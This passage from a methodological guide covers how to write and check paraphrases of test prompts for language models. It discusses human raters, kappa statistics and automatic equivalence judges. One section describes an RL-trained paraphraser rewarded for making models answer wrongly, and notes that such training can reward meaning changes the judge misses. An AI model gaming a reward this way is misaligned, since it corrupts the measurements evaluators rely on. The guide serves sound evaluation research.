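6. Ask for the same form of answer. If the prompt asks for one number without an explanation, your version must too.
7. Do not add facts, hints, examples, roles or opinions, and do not do any of the work for the reader.
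8. Make only the kind of change requested. If you can't do this without breaking another rule, write "no paraphrase".
9. Solve your version using only what it says, and compare the answer with your first one.

These rules are stricter than some tests need. For instance, they prohibit changing "30 minutes" to "half an hour", which Thakur and colleagues allow. If the reply is "no paraphrase", the tester can leave that item out. Chataigner and colleagues instead kept the original sentence when no candidate passed their automatic checks. This probably made the models look more robust, because an unchanged prompt can't reveal sensitivity to wording.

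### Biases of a model paraphraser

Even when a language model paraphrases accurately, it tends to write smoother and more standard prose than people do. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compared human-written texts with versions rephrased by Llama. Llama's versions had much lower perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and their sentences varied less in length. This result makes Romanou and colleagues' worry about standardised questions more plausible, although predictable prompts aren't necessarily easier to answer.

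Newer models don't necessarily write more like people. Kendro and Maloney (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared texts by four ChatGPT models with texts by 240 people. The models differed from the people on all six measures of vocabulary, and the two newest models differed most. One of these, GPT-4.5, had a more varied vocabulary than the older models, so variety alone doesn't make a paraphrase human-like.

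Without specific instructions, models also favour a few kinds of change. When Chataigner and colleagues let GPT-4o and DeepSeek paraphrase freely, an automatic classifier labelled most of their paraphrases as formal style or synonym substitution, though it tended to overuse those labels. Asking for more paraphrases at once may not help much. *Mind the Language Gap* (2025) requested 2, 5 or 10 in a single prompt and found little difference in how closely the paraphrases resembled the original.

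A paraphraser may also produce wordings that suit models from its own family, because those models learned from similar text. GPT-4o mini wrote Lunardi and colleagues' paraphrases and was also one of the models they tested. It was among the most consistent, but several large models from other companies were also very consistent, so this doesn't prove that it had an advantage. Chataigner and colleagues excluded both of their paraphrasers from the models they tested.

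Another precaution is to combine paraphrases from several model families. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) did this by drawing alternative answer options from Claude, GPT and Gemini. To measure the bias directly, a tester could have each family reword the same seeds and check whether models do better on wordings from their own family.

### Searching for wordings that fail

A tester can sample ordinary rewordings or search for ones that make the model fail. Sampling helps estimate how often wording causes failures. A search can find weaknesses that a small sample would miss, but its failure rate is weak evidence of how often users will encounter them.

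Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small paraphraser, based on Qwen2.5-3B, to carry out such a search. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces more of the outputs that earn a high reward. The training had two stages:

1. The paraphraser earned a reward for keeping the meaning of a factual question and for making its paraphrases differ from one another.
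2. It earned an additional reward when another model, which had answered the original question correctly, gave a wrong answer to the paraphrase.

In both stages, DeepSeek-V3 acted as a model judge. If it decided that a paraphrase had changed the meaning, the reward was zero.

The table shows how often the trained paraphraser made models fail on TruthfulQA questions they had originally answered correctly. A failure counted only if the judge accepted the paraphrase.

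| Tested model | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong on at least one of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5 | 6.2% | 14.6% |

Paraphrasers didn't need special training to find failures. DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training, wrote paraphrases that made Qwen2.5-7B fail 50.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the trained paraphraser. But Yu and colleagues told every paraphraser to expose weaknesses, and suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. The results therefore don't show how much more often a model fails in a search for failures than on a sample of normal wordings.

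Selecting paraphrases that cause failures also tends to select those whose meaning has drifted. Suppose 5% of the paraphrases that pass a judge have drifted, and a model gives the "wrong" answer to 80% of these because the answer key no longer applies. If the model also fails 45% of the sound paraphrases, drift accounts for about 9% of its failures. If it fails only 3% of the sound ones, drift accounts for about 58%. The problem therefore becomes more serious as models improve. Reinforcement learning can make it worse by rewarding the paraphraser for changes in meaning that the judge misses.

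The checks on Hallucination-R1 don't rule this out. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% of the trained paraphraser's TruthfulQA questions, while human annotators accepted 83% of a sample. If both figures applied to the same paraphrases, the judge would have accepted at least 4.5% of them that people would reject. That could explain most of GPT-5's 6.2% failure rate, but very little of Llama's 55.1%. The human sample covered only 100 questions, so the true gap could easily be several points larger or smaller. It was also drawn from all the paraphrases, and a sample of the failures would be more informative.

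Researchers encountered this problem before the current generation of models. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls an attack's success rate a "fundamentally flawed" measure because it doesn't show whether the meaning survived. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a paraphraser that was also rewarded for causing errors. Its designers required paraphrases to be grammatical, keep broadly the same content and not contradict the original. They still had to add two more constraints, by trial and error, to prevent undesirable results.

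It is safer if the people checking equivalence don't know which paraphrases caused failures. The tester mixes the paraphrases that caused failures with a similar number that didn't, then gives them all to the checkers. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking checkers directly whether two texts have the same meaning, not just how similar they are.

### How many paraphrases a cluster needs

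The number depends on what the tester wants to learn. For a model's average accuracy, adding seeds usually helps more than adding wordings. If n is the number of seeds and k the number of wordings per seed, the standard error of the average, which is its typical sampling error, is:

standard error = √((B + W/k) / n)

Here B is the variance between problems, because some are harder than others, and W is the variance between wordings of the same problem. For a model with 80% accuracy, the two add up to 0.16. If B is 0.10 and W is 0.06, then 200 seeds give a standard error of 2.8 percentage points with one wording each, 2.4 with five and 2.3 with 20. Using 400 seeds with one wording each gives 2.0.

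Finding rare failures takes many more wordings per seed. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs 14 independent wordings if the model fails on 20% of the possible wordings of a problem, and 59 if it fails on 5%. Near-copies from one paraphraser aren't independent, so 59 of them may be far too few.

Testers can also use early results to decide when to stop adding paraphrases. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for estimating how many rewordings a test needs to produce meaningful results. *The LALA Benchmark* follows this approach, with up to ten versions of each of 222 questions. Every additional paraphrase needs checking, so a small cluster that someone has read carefully may be more useful than a large unread one.

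### Wordings that real users would write

Records of real conversations are the most direct source of users' wordings, but testers often can't use them for privacy reasons. Testers can instead ask people to write prompts without showing them the seed. For the pen problem, they could show participants a picture of four packs of 6 pens, explain that Maya gives away 5 pens, and ask how they would ask a chatbot how many she has left.

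The image captions in MSCOCO, which researchers also use as paraphrases, show the strength and weakness of this approach. Five people described each image separately, so they didn't copy one another's wording, but they may have mentioned different things. So a checker would have to make sure that each new pen prompt includes all the numbers.

Encouraging people to avoid the seed's words can make their writing less natural. In Srikanth and colleagues' study, where workers could see their word overlap, one worker changed "high school friends" to "alumni from high school". The researchers rejected this paraphrase because alumni aren't necessarily friends.

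Models can also imitate groups of users. *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors* (2025) had models write paraphrases according to a user's age and gender, and used human evaluators to study them. Chataigner and colleagues included African American English among their five kinds of change, using features from earlier linguistic research, but none of their three raters had formal expertise in the dialect. A model may produce a caricature of how a group writes, so people who use that variety of English should check whether they would write such a prompt.

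## Checking equivalence with human raters

A person who did not write the paraphrase should check that it is still the same request as the original. People are slower and more expensive than software, but testers usually judge automatic checks by how well they match human verdicts, so a flawed human check can make the automatic ones unreliable too.

### A rating procedure

Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, reworded instructions for ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which a model carries out household tasks such as putting a book on a side table. Their procedure for checking the rewordings was mostly sound. Three people checked 328 of the 6,554 rewordings, drawn from all 29 types of change, and each decided alone whether the rewording gave the same task as the original. They finished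 before the researchers tested any model, and their instructions did not hint at which verdict would favour the benchmark. However, the raters belonged to the researchers' own group, and the sample contained no deliberately faulty pairs.

A tester could fix both problems with a procedure like this:

1. Decide what counts as equivalent, and turn it into a question with a few worked examples.
2. Choose raters who did not write the paraphrases, who know the subject well enough to answer the prompts, and who have not seen any tested model's answers.
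3. Show them the complete prompts, including any passage and answer options.
4. Mix in non-equivalent pairs with the kinds of fault that paraphrasers really introduce. For the pen seed, these could include "gives away 5 packs", "gives away about 5 pens" and the version in which Maya gives pens away before she buys any.
5. Have at least three people rate every pair independently, and record their verdicts before they discuss anything.
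6. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance.

Raters who know the models' answers can bias the results even if they are honest. They will probably look harder for a fault in a paraphrase that several models failed on than in one that every model handled. The tester then removes more of the failures than of the successes, and the models look more robust than they are.

The rule for resolving disagreements among raters also affects which pairs count as equivalent. In the sample that Kim and colleagues checked, all three raters accepted 289 pairs, and at least two accepted 324. The researchers then examined the 39 pairs on which the raters disagreed and judged only 30 of them equivalent, which brought the total to 319. They therefore rejected at least five pairs that a majority had accepted.

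A stricter rule is to keep a paraphrase only if all the raters accept it. Suppose each of three raters misses 20% of the faulty paraphrases and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent. A majority vote lets through 10.4% of the faulty paraphrases, while requiring unanimity lets through only 0.8%. Unanimity also rejects 14% of the sound ones, compared with 0.7% for a majority vote, but a new paraphrase usually takes little effort to write. In practice the benefit is smaller, because raters tend to miss the same subtle faults.

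Faults can also be concentrated in one kind of paraphrase, which an overall pass rate doesn't show. Only 2.7% of the sample, nine pairs, failed the check, but all nine involved replaced words, and the listed examples all rename an object, such as "wipe" for "cloth". If all nine rename an object, and the sample was spread evenly over the 29 types, about 8% of the pairs with an object synonym failed. Kim and colleagues kept the nine in the benchmark because some are real but rare synonyms, such as "love apple" for "tomato". Keeping them is reasonable in a test of vocabulary, but a tester should score such items separately.

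### What to ask the raters

Testers can ask raters whether two prompts have the same meaning, set the same task or have the same correct answer. The same pair can get different verdicts depending on which question is asked. "Same meaning" is the vaguest question, and "same correct answer" leads raters to accept paraphrases that solve part of the task for the model.

More detailed questions leave less to the rater's judgment. Faghih and colleagues asked whether two questions "ask the exact same thing". Yu and colleagues told raters to accept a pair only if the paraphrase did not add, remove or change important entities, relations or conditions, or the part of the question that determines the answer. That instruction would help a rater notice that "about 5 pens" changes a quantity. Romanou and colleagues, who were checking damage such as typos, asked whether the original answer was still correct.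 If it wasn't, raters also had to say whether the problem was in a logical word, a mathematical expression or a scientific term. Recording the reason is useful because it shows which mistakes the paraphraser keeps making.

Researchers can also check separately whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning and whether it keeps the correct answer. *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and colleagues, 2023) used both checks to build PaRTE, a test for models that decide whether one text, the premise, probably implies another, the hypothesis. Software paraphrased one or both texts, and crowd workers scored each paraphrase from 0 (irrelevant or contradictory) to 100 (identical in meaning). The researchers kept only paraphrases that scored above 75. They then checked the original labels, "entailed" or "not entailed", by hand and removed 52 of the 1,178 remaining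 examples (4%) whose label might no longer be right.

One of the examples they kept shows why a meaning score isn't enough. The original premise says that the cost of security at a summit "is expected to top $150 million", and the paraphrase says that it "will top $150 million". Both premises support the example's hypothesis, which is that security will probably cost more than that. But only the paraphrase would support a hypothesis that the cost is certain to exceed $150 million. Raters who saw just the two premises couldn't know whether the difference mattered.

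Keeping the 52 examples could have changed the results noticeably. RoBERTa, the most robust model in the study, changed its prediction on 8% of the final 1,126 examples, or about 90 of them. If the 52 had stayed in and RoBERTa had correctly changed its prediction on all of them, its apparent flip rate would have been 12%.

### What kappa measures

Raters who accept nearly everything will agree often, whether or not they read carefully. Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this by comparing the agreement between two raters with the agreement expected by chance:

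κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pairs on which the raters agree. The chance level, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own rate of yes and no verdicts but assigned them at random. The table shows two invented sets of 100 pairs, both rated by Ana and Ben.

| | Half the pairs equivalent | Nearly all pairs equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say "equivalent" | 47 | 94 |
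| Both say "not equivalent" | 47 | 0 |
| Only Ana says "equivalent" | 3 | 3 |
| Only Ben says "equivalent" | 3 | 3 |
| Observed agreement, pₒ | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Chance agreement, pₑ | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Kappa | 0.88 | −0.03 |

Ana and Ben agree on 94 pairs in each set. In the lopsided set, each of them says "equivalent" 97% of the time, so they would agree by chance on about 94% of pairs (0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03). Their actual agreement is no better than that, so kappa is about zero.

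This happens with real data. The counts that Kim and colleagues report imply that two of their raters agreed on an average pair 92% of the time. But Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, works out at only about 0.05. For comparison, Romanou and colleagues report a lower agreement of 89% among three experts but a kappa of 0.71. (Theirs is a weighted kappa, which counts some disagreements as worse than others, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

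The raters accepted the vast majority of the household instructions, so a kappa of 0.05 doesn't mean the instructions were bad. Kappa was low because the raters rarely rejected the same ones. When one rater rejected a pair, each of the others had only a 9% chance of rejecting it too. This sample has too few rejections to measure how well the raters recognise a faulty paraphrase.

Planting faults, or pairs known to be non-equivalent, helps here. Suppose a tester adds 50 of them to the lopsided set. Ana and Ben both reject 46, and each wrongly accepts a different 2 of the remaining 4. Kappa rises from −0.03 to 0.85, even though their verdicts on the original 100 pairs haven't changed. But a tester can inflate kappa by planting very obvious faults, so it's best to report the share of planted faults that each rater caught, along with the full counts for the real pairs.

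Lopsided verdicts may also explain an odd result in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which used kappa to compare the scores that model judges gave under different wordings. Kappa was 0.21 for yes-or-no questions and 0.28 for questions with a longer scale. Yet the verdict under the original wording matched the most common verdict in 94.7% of the yes-or-no cases and in only 44.0% of the others. The study treats the low kappa as a sign of hidden instability. But most replies probably deserve a yes to a question like "Is the response understandable?", and kappa can then be low even if the judge's verdicts rarely change.

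### Agreement on the wrong standard

High agreement shows only that raters applied similar standards, which may be the wrong ones. If Ana and Ben both think "paraphrase" means "roughly the same", they will both accept "about 5 pens" and reach a perfect kappa, even though the prompt has no exact answer. Bhagat and Hovy's annotators accepted most changes of this kind because their standard was approximate meaning.

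Testers also sometimes report how often raters agree with automatic checks, rather than with one another. Faghih and colleagues had five people judge about 1,250 pairs and found that their verdicts matched the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gives similar figures and states that they measure this kind of agreement. It also reports identical numbers of pairs for three of the same benchmarks, so it may not be independent evidence. The checks had already accepted these pairs, so a rater who said yes to everything would have scored 100%.

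### Agreement varies with the kind of change

Human ratings of a paraphrase can depend heavily on the kind of change made, as they did for AUGMENT, the paraphrasing method of Chataigner and colleagues. Two people judged each paraphrase on instruction-following, meaning and realism, and a third broke ties. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for paraphrases by GPT-4o and the second for those by DeepSeek-V3.1.

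| Kind of change | Valid | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepositions | 82% / 65% | 0.76 / 0.92 |
| Formal style | 92% / 89% | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| African American English | 72% / 76% | 0.45 / 0.59 |
| Active or passive voice | 33% / 39% | 0.51 / 0.33 |
| Synonyms | 77% / 62% | 0.23 / 0.16 |

Lopsided verdicts can't explain the low kappa for synonyms, because the verdicts on formal style were more lopsided and had a much higher kappa. If each rater accepted about 62% of DeepSeek's synonym paraphrases, a kappa of 0.16 means they agreed on only about 61% of them, compared with the 53% expected by chance.

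Most of the disagreements were about realism, which makes the result less alarming for anyone who uses synonyms in a cluster. For example, one rater found a sentence beginning "An academic conference is being attended by" unnatural, and the other didn't mind. A tester who only needs equivalence could ignore that dispute. Other disagreements were about meaning. The raters split on whether "missed a lot of work" could become "avoided a lot of work", which suggests that the people stayed away on purpose. The published kappa combines all three criteria, so it doesn't measure how well the raters agreed about meaning alone. It would be better to collect and report a separate verdict on each criterion.

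### Is 76 out of 100 equivalent?

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, three annotators compared the judging prompts in pairs and rated whether both required the same evaluation task. The average rating was 76 on a scale from 0 to 100, and kappa was 0.78. The paper reports that the annotators judged the prompts "highly equivalent".

An average of 76 does not show that every pair is equivalent. On a five-point scale, 76 corresponds to a rating of about 4, or "mostly the same". Nearly every pair could have scored about 76, or three quarters could have scored 100 and the rest almost nothing. The high kappa makes it less likely that all the pairs scored alike, because kappa is high only when ratings vary and the raters agree on which pairs deserve the higher ones. The annotators therefore probably agreed that some pairs matched less well than others. PaRTE's cut-off of 75 offers little reassurance,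 because Verma and colleagues applied it to each paraphrase instead of to an average, and still had to remove 4% of the examples afterwards.

The wording of the prompts gives more reason to doubt that they are equivalent. In one group, the prompts ask a judge to rate a reply from 1 to 10. The original tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. One rewording lists accuracy, completeness and whether the reply fully addresses the question, while another lists clarity, usefulness and suitability for the context. A correct but muddled reply could reasonably score higher under the first rewording than under the second. In another group, the original says that an answer must not contain contradictions, but one rewording mentions them only in its description of the lowest score.

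Model judges' ratings were less consistent across the wordings that list different qualities (an average kappa of 0.28) than across prompts that ask whether the evidence supports an answer (0.69). Changed criteria could account for part of that gap, but the quality prompts also use a ten-point scale instead of a five-point one, which leaves more room for small differences. The rating of 76 supports calling the prompts similar on average, but a tester would need each pair's score to decide which prompts to keep.

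### Judging pairs or answering both versions

A tester can have people follow the prompts and compare their results, rather than ask them whether the prompts are equivalent. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* did this as well. Ten other people scored replies using the different wordings, and never scored the same item under two wordings in a row. Their scores had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, while the five model judges averaged 0.40. This is better evidence for the study's main claim than the rating of 76, because it suggests that people could follow the reworded prompts without changing their scores much. However, the study's appendix labels one group of closely matched prompts as the user-study group. If people used only those, their consistency is weak evidence about the prompts with different criteria.

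Asking raters to answer the prompts can reveal problems that they may miss when comparing two prompts. A rater who has just read the pen seed knows that Maya gives away pens from the packs she bought, and may read a reordered version the same way. A rater who sees only "Maya gives away 5 pens. She buys 4 packs of 6 pens" may well answer 24. Because reading one version can affect how a rater interprets another, each rater should normally answer only one version, or answer the two a long time apart.

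The disadvantage of using human raters is that they also disagree for reasons unrelated to wording, such as mistakes and differences of opinion on subjective questions. Testers therefore need to know how often raters disagree when given the same wording, which is the human equivalent of the noise floor. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* cites earlier work in which rewording the guidelines for annotators lowered kappa from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators had confirmed that the task was the same.

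Collecting independent answers also takes many more people than having raters compare paraphrases with the seed. Suppose 95% of readers answer 19 to the seed and 70% answer 19 to an ambiguous paraphrase. A tester needs about 35 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. A cluster with 20 paraphrases would need more than 700 answers, compared with 60 verdicts if three raters judge each paraphrase. It therefore makes sense to have raters judge every pair, and to collect independent answers only for the paraphrases they disagree about and a small sample of those they accept.

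## Checking equivalence automatically

People can't read every paraphrase in a cluster set with thousands of prompts, so software usually does at least the first check. The common methods are embedding similarity, two-way entailment, a model judge, and exact comparison of details. They fail in different ways, as the faulty pen paraphrase shows.

### Four checks on the pen problem

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Testers treat each list as a vector, an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and measure the cosine of the angle between two of them:

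similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

A crude version uses word counts as the vectors. The pen seed contains "pens" three times, "packs" twice and 19 other words once each. The faulty paraphrase, in which Maya "gives away 5 packs", has "pens" twice and "packs" three times. The similarity is (19 + 6 + 6) / (19 + 9 + 4), or 0.97. The sound paraphrases all score lower: 0.96 for the discourse version, 0.91 for the syntactic one and 0.81 for the lexical one. Any threshold that removed the faulty paraphrase would therefore also remove all the sound ones. A learned embedding would do better with "store" and "shop", because it gives synonyms similar vectors, but changing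 one noun in a 24-word prompt would probably still leave the score very high.

An entailment classifier takes two texts and gives the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To check for two-way entailment, the tester runs the classifier in both directions and sets a minimum probability of entailment for each. Giving away 5 pens doesn't imply giving away 5 packs, or the reverse, so a good classifier should reject the faulty paraphrase. Running both directions also catches lost detail, since "gives away 5 pens" implies "gives away some pens" but not vice versa. These classifiers are trained mostly on statements, which makes them less suited to questions. The tester can use the classifier to compare the facts in the two prompts and check the final questions separately.

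A model can judge whether the two prompts are interchangeable. It may miss the changed word if it compares only their overall similarity, but solving each prompt should reveal that Maya can't give away more packs than she has.

Exact comparison extracts the numbers, names and negations from each prompt and checks that they match. Both versions contain 6, 4, 5 and "Maya", and neither contains a negation, so the faulty paraphrase passes. A stricter program that also compared the noun after each number would catch "5 packs". Exact comparison takes little compute and reliably catches a slip such as "gives away 6 pens", but it wrongly rejects "half a dozen" as a replacement for 6. It also depends on its list of negation words, and a list with only "not" and "no" would miss the negation in "Patient denies chest pain".

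### High similarity, different meaning

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, collected 108,463 pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They made many pairs by swapping words within a sentence, which gives a word-count similarity of exactly 1. Five people judged whether the sentences in each pair had the same meaning.

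After training on pairs of questions from the website Quora, BERT, a language model of that period, scored over 90% on ordinary Quora pairs but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Only 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that labeled every pair a paraphrase would have done about as well. In the Quora training data, pairs with identical words are usually paraphrases, and BERT seems to have learned that shortcut. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised its score to 85%, whereas a model that ignored word order didn't learn to tell the pairs apart.

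Testers still use similarity thresholds but disagree about where to set them. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes 0.80 as a common threshold for high similarity. Alkaeed and colleagues report that TextFooler, a program that replaces words with synonyms to make models fail, required a similarity above 0.84. Even then, they report, people found a changed meaning in 3% of cases. They also report that *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* put the necessary threshold at 0.98. These figures aren't directly comparable, because embedding models spread their scores differently. A tester would have to calibrate a threshold for one embedding model, using pairs already judged to be equivalent or not.

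At the low end, Moore and Shah (2025) treat similarities of 64% to 72% on one benchmark and 62% to 78% on another as high. Their paper, *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, studies autoformalization, the translation of mathematical statements in ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check. They conclude from these scores that their paraphrases largely preserve meaning and that differences in the models' output come mostly from wording. They report no other check of equivalence.

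A similarity of 70% suggests that two statements are about the same topic, but it can't show that they state the same theorem. "Prove that n is even if n² is even" and "Prove that n² is even if n is even" contain the same words but are different theorems with different proofs. A low score is also weak evidence that the meaning has changed, since a correct paraphrase may use different notation.

Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote Moore and Shah's paraphrases from the formal statements, which are the correct answers to the task. When Claude translated its own paraphrases into the formal language Lean, 47% of its first attempts compiled, compared with 37% for the original statements. The new wording may have been easier for Claude, or the paraphrases may have spelled out details that the originals left implicit, and the similarity scores can't distinguish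 these explanations.

Formal statements allow a much stricter check. *SemantEq* (2026) checks whether each statement in a pair implies the other. It wrongly accepted no pair in its main test, but it accepted only 65.6% of the truly equivalent pairs. It also needs extra checks to reject unrelated statements that are logically equivalent only because both are true. No such method exists for most everyday prompts.

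Similarity scores are most useful for removing obvious failures, such as when a paraphraser refuses or answers the question instead of rewording it. They are much less useful for confirming that the remaining paraphrases are equivalent. Romanou and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.962 between prompts and versions with typos, extra spaces and similar damage, and take this as evidence that the meaning was preserved. Edits that small would probably score high even if a few of them changed the answer. The prompts in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* had an average similarity of 0.93, although some of them told the judge to consider different qualities.

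### Detectors that handle only some pairs

Entailment and paraphrase classifiers can avoid the weakness of similarity scores, but a classifier that does well on one test may not do well on another. Michail and colleagues built PARAPHRASUS from ten datasets to measure how performance varies across tests. They trained XLM-R, a small classifier, on PAWS pairs and compared it with Llama 3 8B. The table gives both models' error rates, with a column for each of the two wordings of the question they asked Llama.

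| Type of pair | XLM-R trained on PAWS | Llama, "paraphrases" | Llama, "semantically equivalent" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAWS pairs in several languages | 15.2% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Very similar sentences, some of them paraphrases | 54.1% | 56.2% | 37.6% |
| Related sentences that aren't paraphrases | 30.0% | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| Short, certain paraphrases | 31.4% | 9.0% | 34.7% |

XLM-R did best on the kind of pair it had trained on, but it accepted 30% of the related sentences that weren't paraphrases. Michail and colleagues couldn't establish why it generalised so badly. The wording that made Llama reject far more true paraphrases also cut its false acceptances from 9.3% to 1.2%. None of the detectors was useful on the very similar sentences. Only 32% of those pairs are paraphrases, so answering "no" every time would have produced fewer errors than any of the detectors did.

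False rejections matter too, because they can remove one kind of rewording from a cluster. Llama rejected "The disaster saddened the girl" as a paraphrase of "The girl was saddened by the disaster" under every version of the question. If a judge with that weakness screens a cluster, few passives will remain, and the tester will learn little about how models handle them. Newer models should judge this pair correctly, but the tester still needs to check the judge on the kinds of rewording in the cluster.

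### How well do newer model judges do?

A November 2026 experiment suggests that model judges can overlook a change in meaning when the surrounding words change too. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) strengthened or weakened one claim in each of 80 passages, for example by changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". One version left the rest of the passage unchanged, while in another a model reworded everything except the altered sentence. Four model judges decided whether each version preserved the original meaning. They also judged the reworded version with a short checklist covering facts, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and cause.

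The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the altered passages.

| Judge | Only the claim changed | Rest reworded too | Rest reworded, with checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Sometimes a judge detected the change and approved it anyway. DeepSeek accepted a passage in which "often" had become "always", describing the shift as minor, but rejected it when given the checklist. The error seems to have come from the standard the judge applied, not from a failure to detect the change.

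The rewording also introduced other possible shifts in 20 of the 24 passages that Kaliutau reviewed, so distraction alone can't explain the higher error rates, but the extra shifts make the approvals harder to defend. All four judges are relatively small or fast models, and stronger ones may do better. The experiment doesn't show how many sound paraphrases the checklist would reject, because its only harmless change was an added heading. GLM with the checklist still rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading had been added.

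Other researchers have written detailed instructions for judges. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) defines equivalence as the same intent, constraints and meaning, with no requirement added or removed. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) has a judge compare loan summaries item by item before giving a verdict. An instruction for prompts like the pen problem could combine these ideas:

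1. List every number in each prompt, together with what it counts.
2. List the names, conditions, negations and words such as "about", "only" and "must". Report every mismatch.
3. List anything that the paraphrase adds or leaves out.
4. Solve each prompt separately, using only what it says.
5. Accept the pair only if both prompts ask the same question, have the same answer and require the same work.

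The tester should finalize this instruction before seeing any results, because its wording can change a judge's verdicts too. Verdicts can also vary randomly between runs. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, five runs with identical prompts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 at a temperature close to zero and 0.39 at 0.7.

### Several checks in sequence

Alkaeed and colleagues combined entailment classifiers, model judges and a clinician to check their medical prompts. GPT-4o mini wrote 2,000 candidate rewordings. Three entailment classifiers, one trained on medical text, then compared each candidate with its seed. A classifier accepted a pair if it assigned entailment a probability of at least 0.85 in both directions and assigned contradiction a low enough probability. The 0.85 cutoff isn't comparable with a similarity threshold. A candidate went forward if at least two classifiers accepted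 it.

| Stage | Kept | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment classifiers | 1,776 | 224 |
| Model judges, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3 | 1,753 | 23 |
| Clinician's final decision | 1,761 | 15 |

The judges had to reject any candidate that changed the diagnosis, medication, symptoms, test results or overall clinical context. The clinician reviewed all 1,776 candidates without seeing the judges' verdicts, and later reinstated 8 of the 23 that the judges had rejected. The other 15 were the clinician's only final rejections, so the judges apparently caught everything a human expert would have removed.

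That is good evidence for the prompts that Alkaeed and colleagues kept, although it depends on one clinician. It is weaker evidence for the classifiers, which did most of the filtering, because no one reports reviewing the 224 candidates the classifiers rejected. If they mainly rejected translations from clinical into everyday language, for instance, the final clusters contain too few of the rewordings that patients would write. Alkaeed and colleagues also chose the 0.85 threshold by comparing the classifiers' decisions with the model judges'. Human verdicts on a sample of accepted and rejected candidates would have been a more independent guide.

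### How many faulty paraphrases remain

The share of faulty paraphrases that remains depends on the judge's error rates and on how many candidates had drifted in meaning. If 100 of 1,000 candidates have drifted, and a judge passes 97% of the sound ones and 30% of the drifted ones, then 30 of the 903 paraphrases that pass are faulty, or about 3.3%.

| | Candidates | Passed by the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
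| Sound | 900 | 873 |
| Drifted | 100 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 903 |

The judge has reduced the faulty share from 10% to 30/903, or 3.3%, which can still distort the score of a model that rarely flips. In general, if a share d of the candidates has drifted, and the judge passes a share m of the drifted ones and s of the sound ones, then:

faulty share = dm / (dm + (1 − d)s)

The same judge does much worse with a careless paraphraser. If 40% of the candidates have drifted, 17% of those it passes are faulty.

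Overall agreement with the correct verdicts hides this problem. The judge is right about 943 of the 1,000 candidates, but a judge that accepted every candidate would be right about 900. Testers should therefore measure m and s separately, on pairs with known verdicts. Estimating m precisely takes a fair number of faulty pairs. If a judge passes 15 of 50 faulty pairs, the 95% confidence interval for m runs from about 19% to 44%, so the faulty share in the example could be anywhere from 2.1% to 4.8%.

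A model can agree with human experts on most prompts and still miss most of those whose meaning has changed. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 2,400 prompts with typos, deleted words, or words split or run together, and it found only five in which the damage affected crucial information. Its verdicts matched those of human experts 94% of the time. But if GPT-5 rejected only about 0.2% of the prompts that the experts saw, nearly all of the 6% disagreement must come from prompts that the experts rejected and GPT-5 accepted. The true rate of damaged meaning may therefore be closer to 6% than to 0.2%.

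### Why a second judge may add little

As with human raters, requiring two judges to accept a paraphrase helps less if they miss the same faults. The table continues the example with two equally good judges and shows how the benefit changes with the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones.

| Judges | Paraphrases kept | Faulty | Faulty share |
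| --- | --- | --- | --- |
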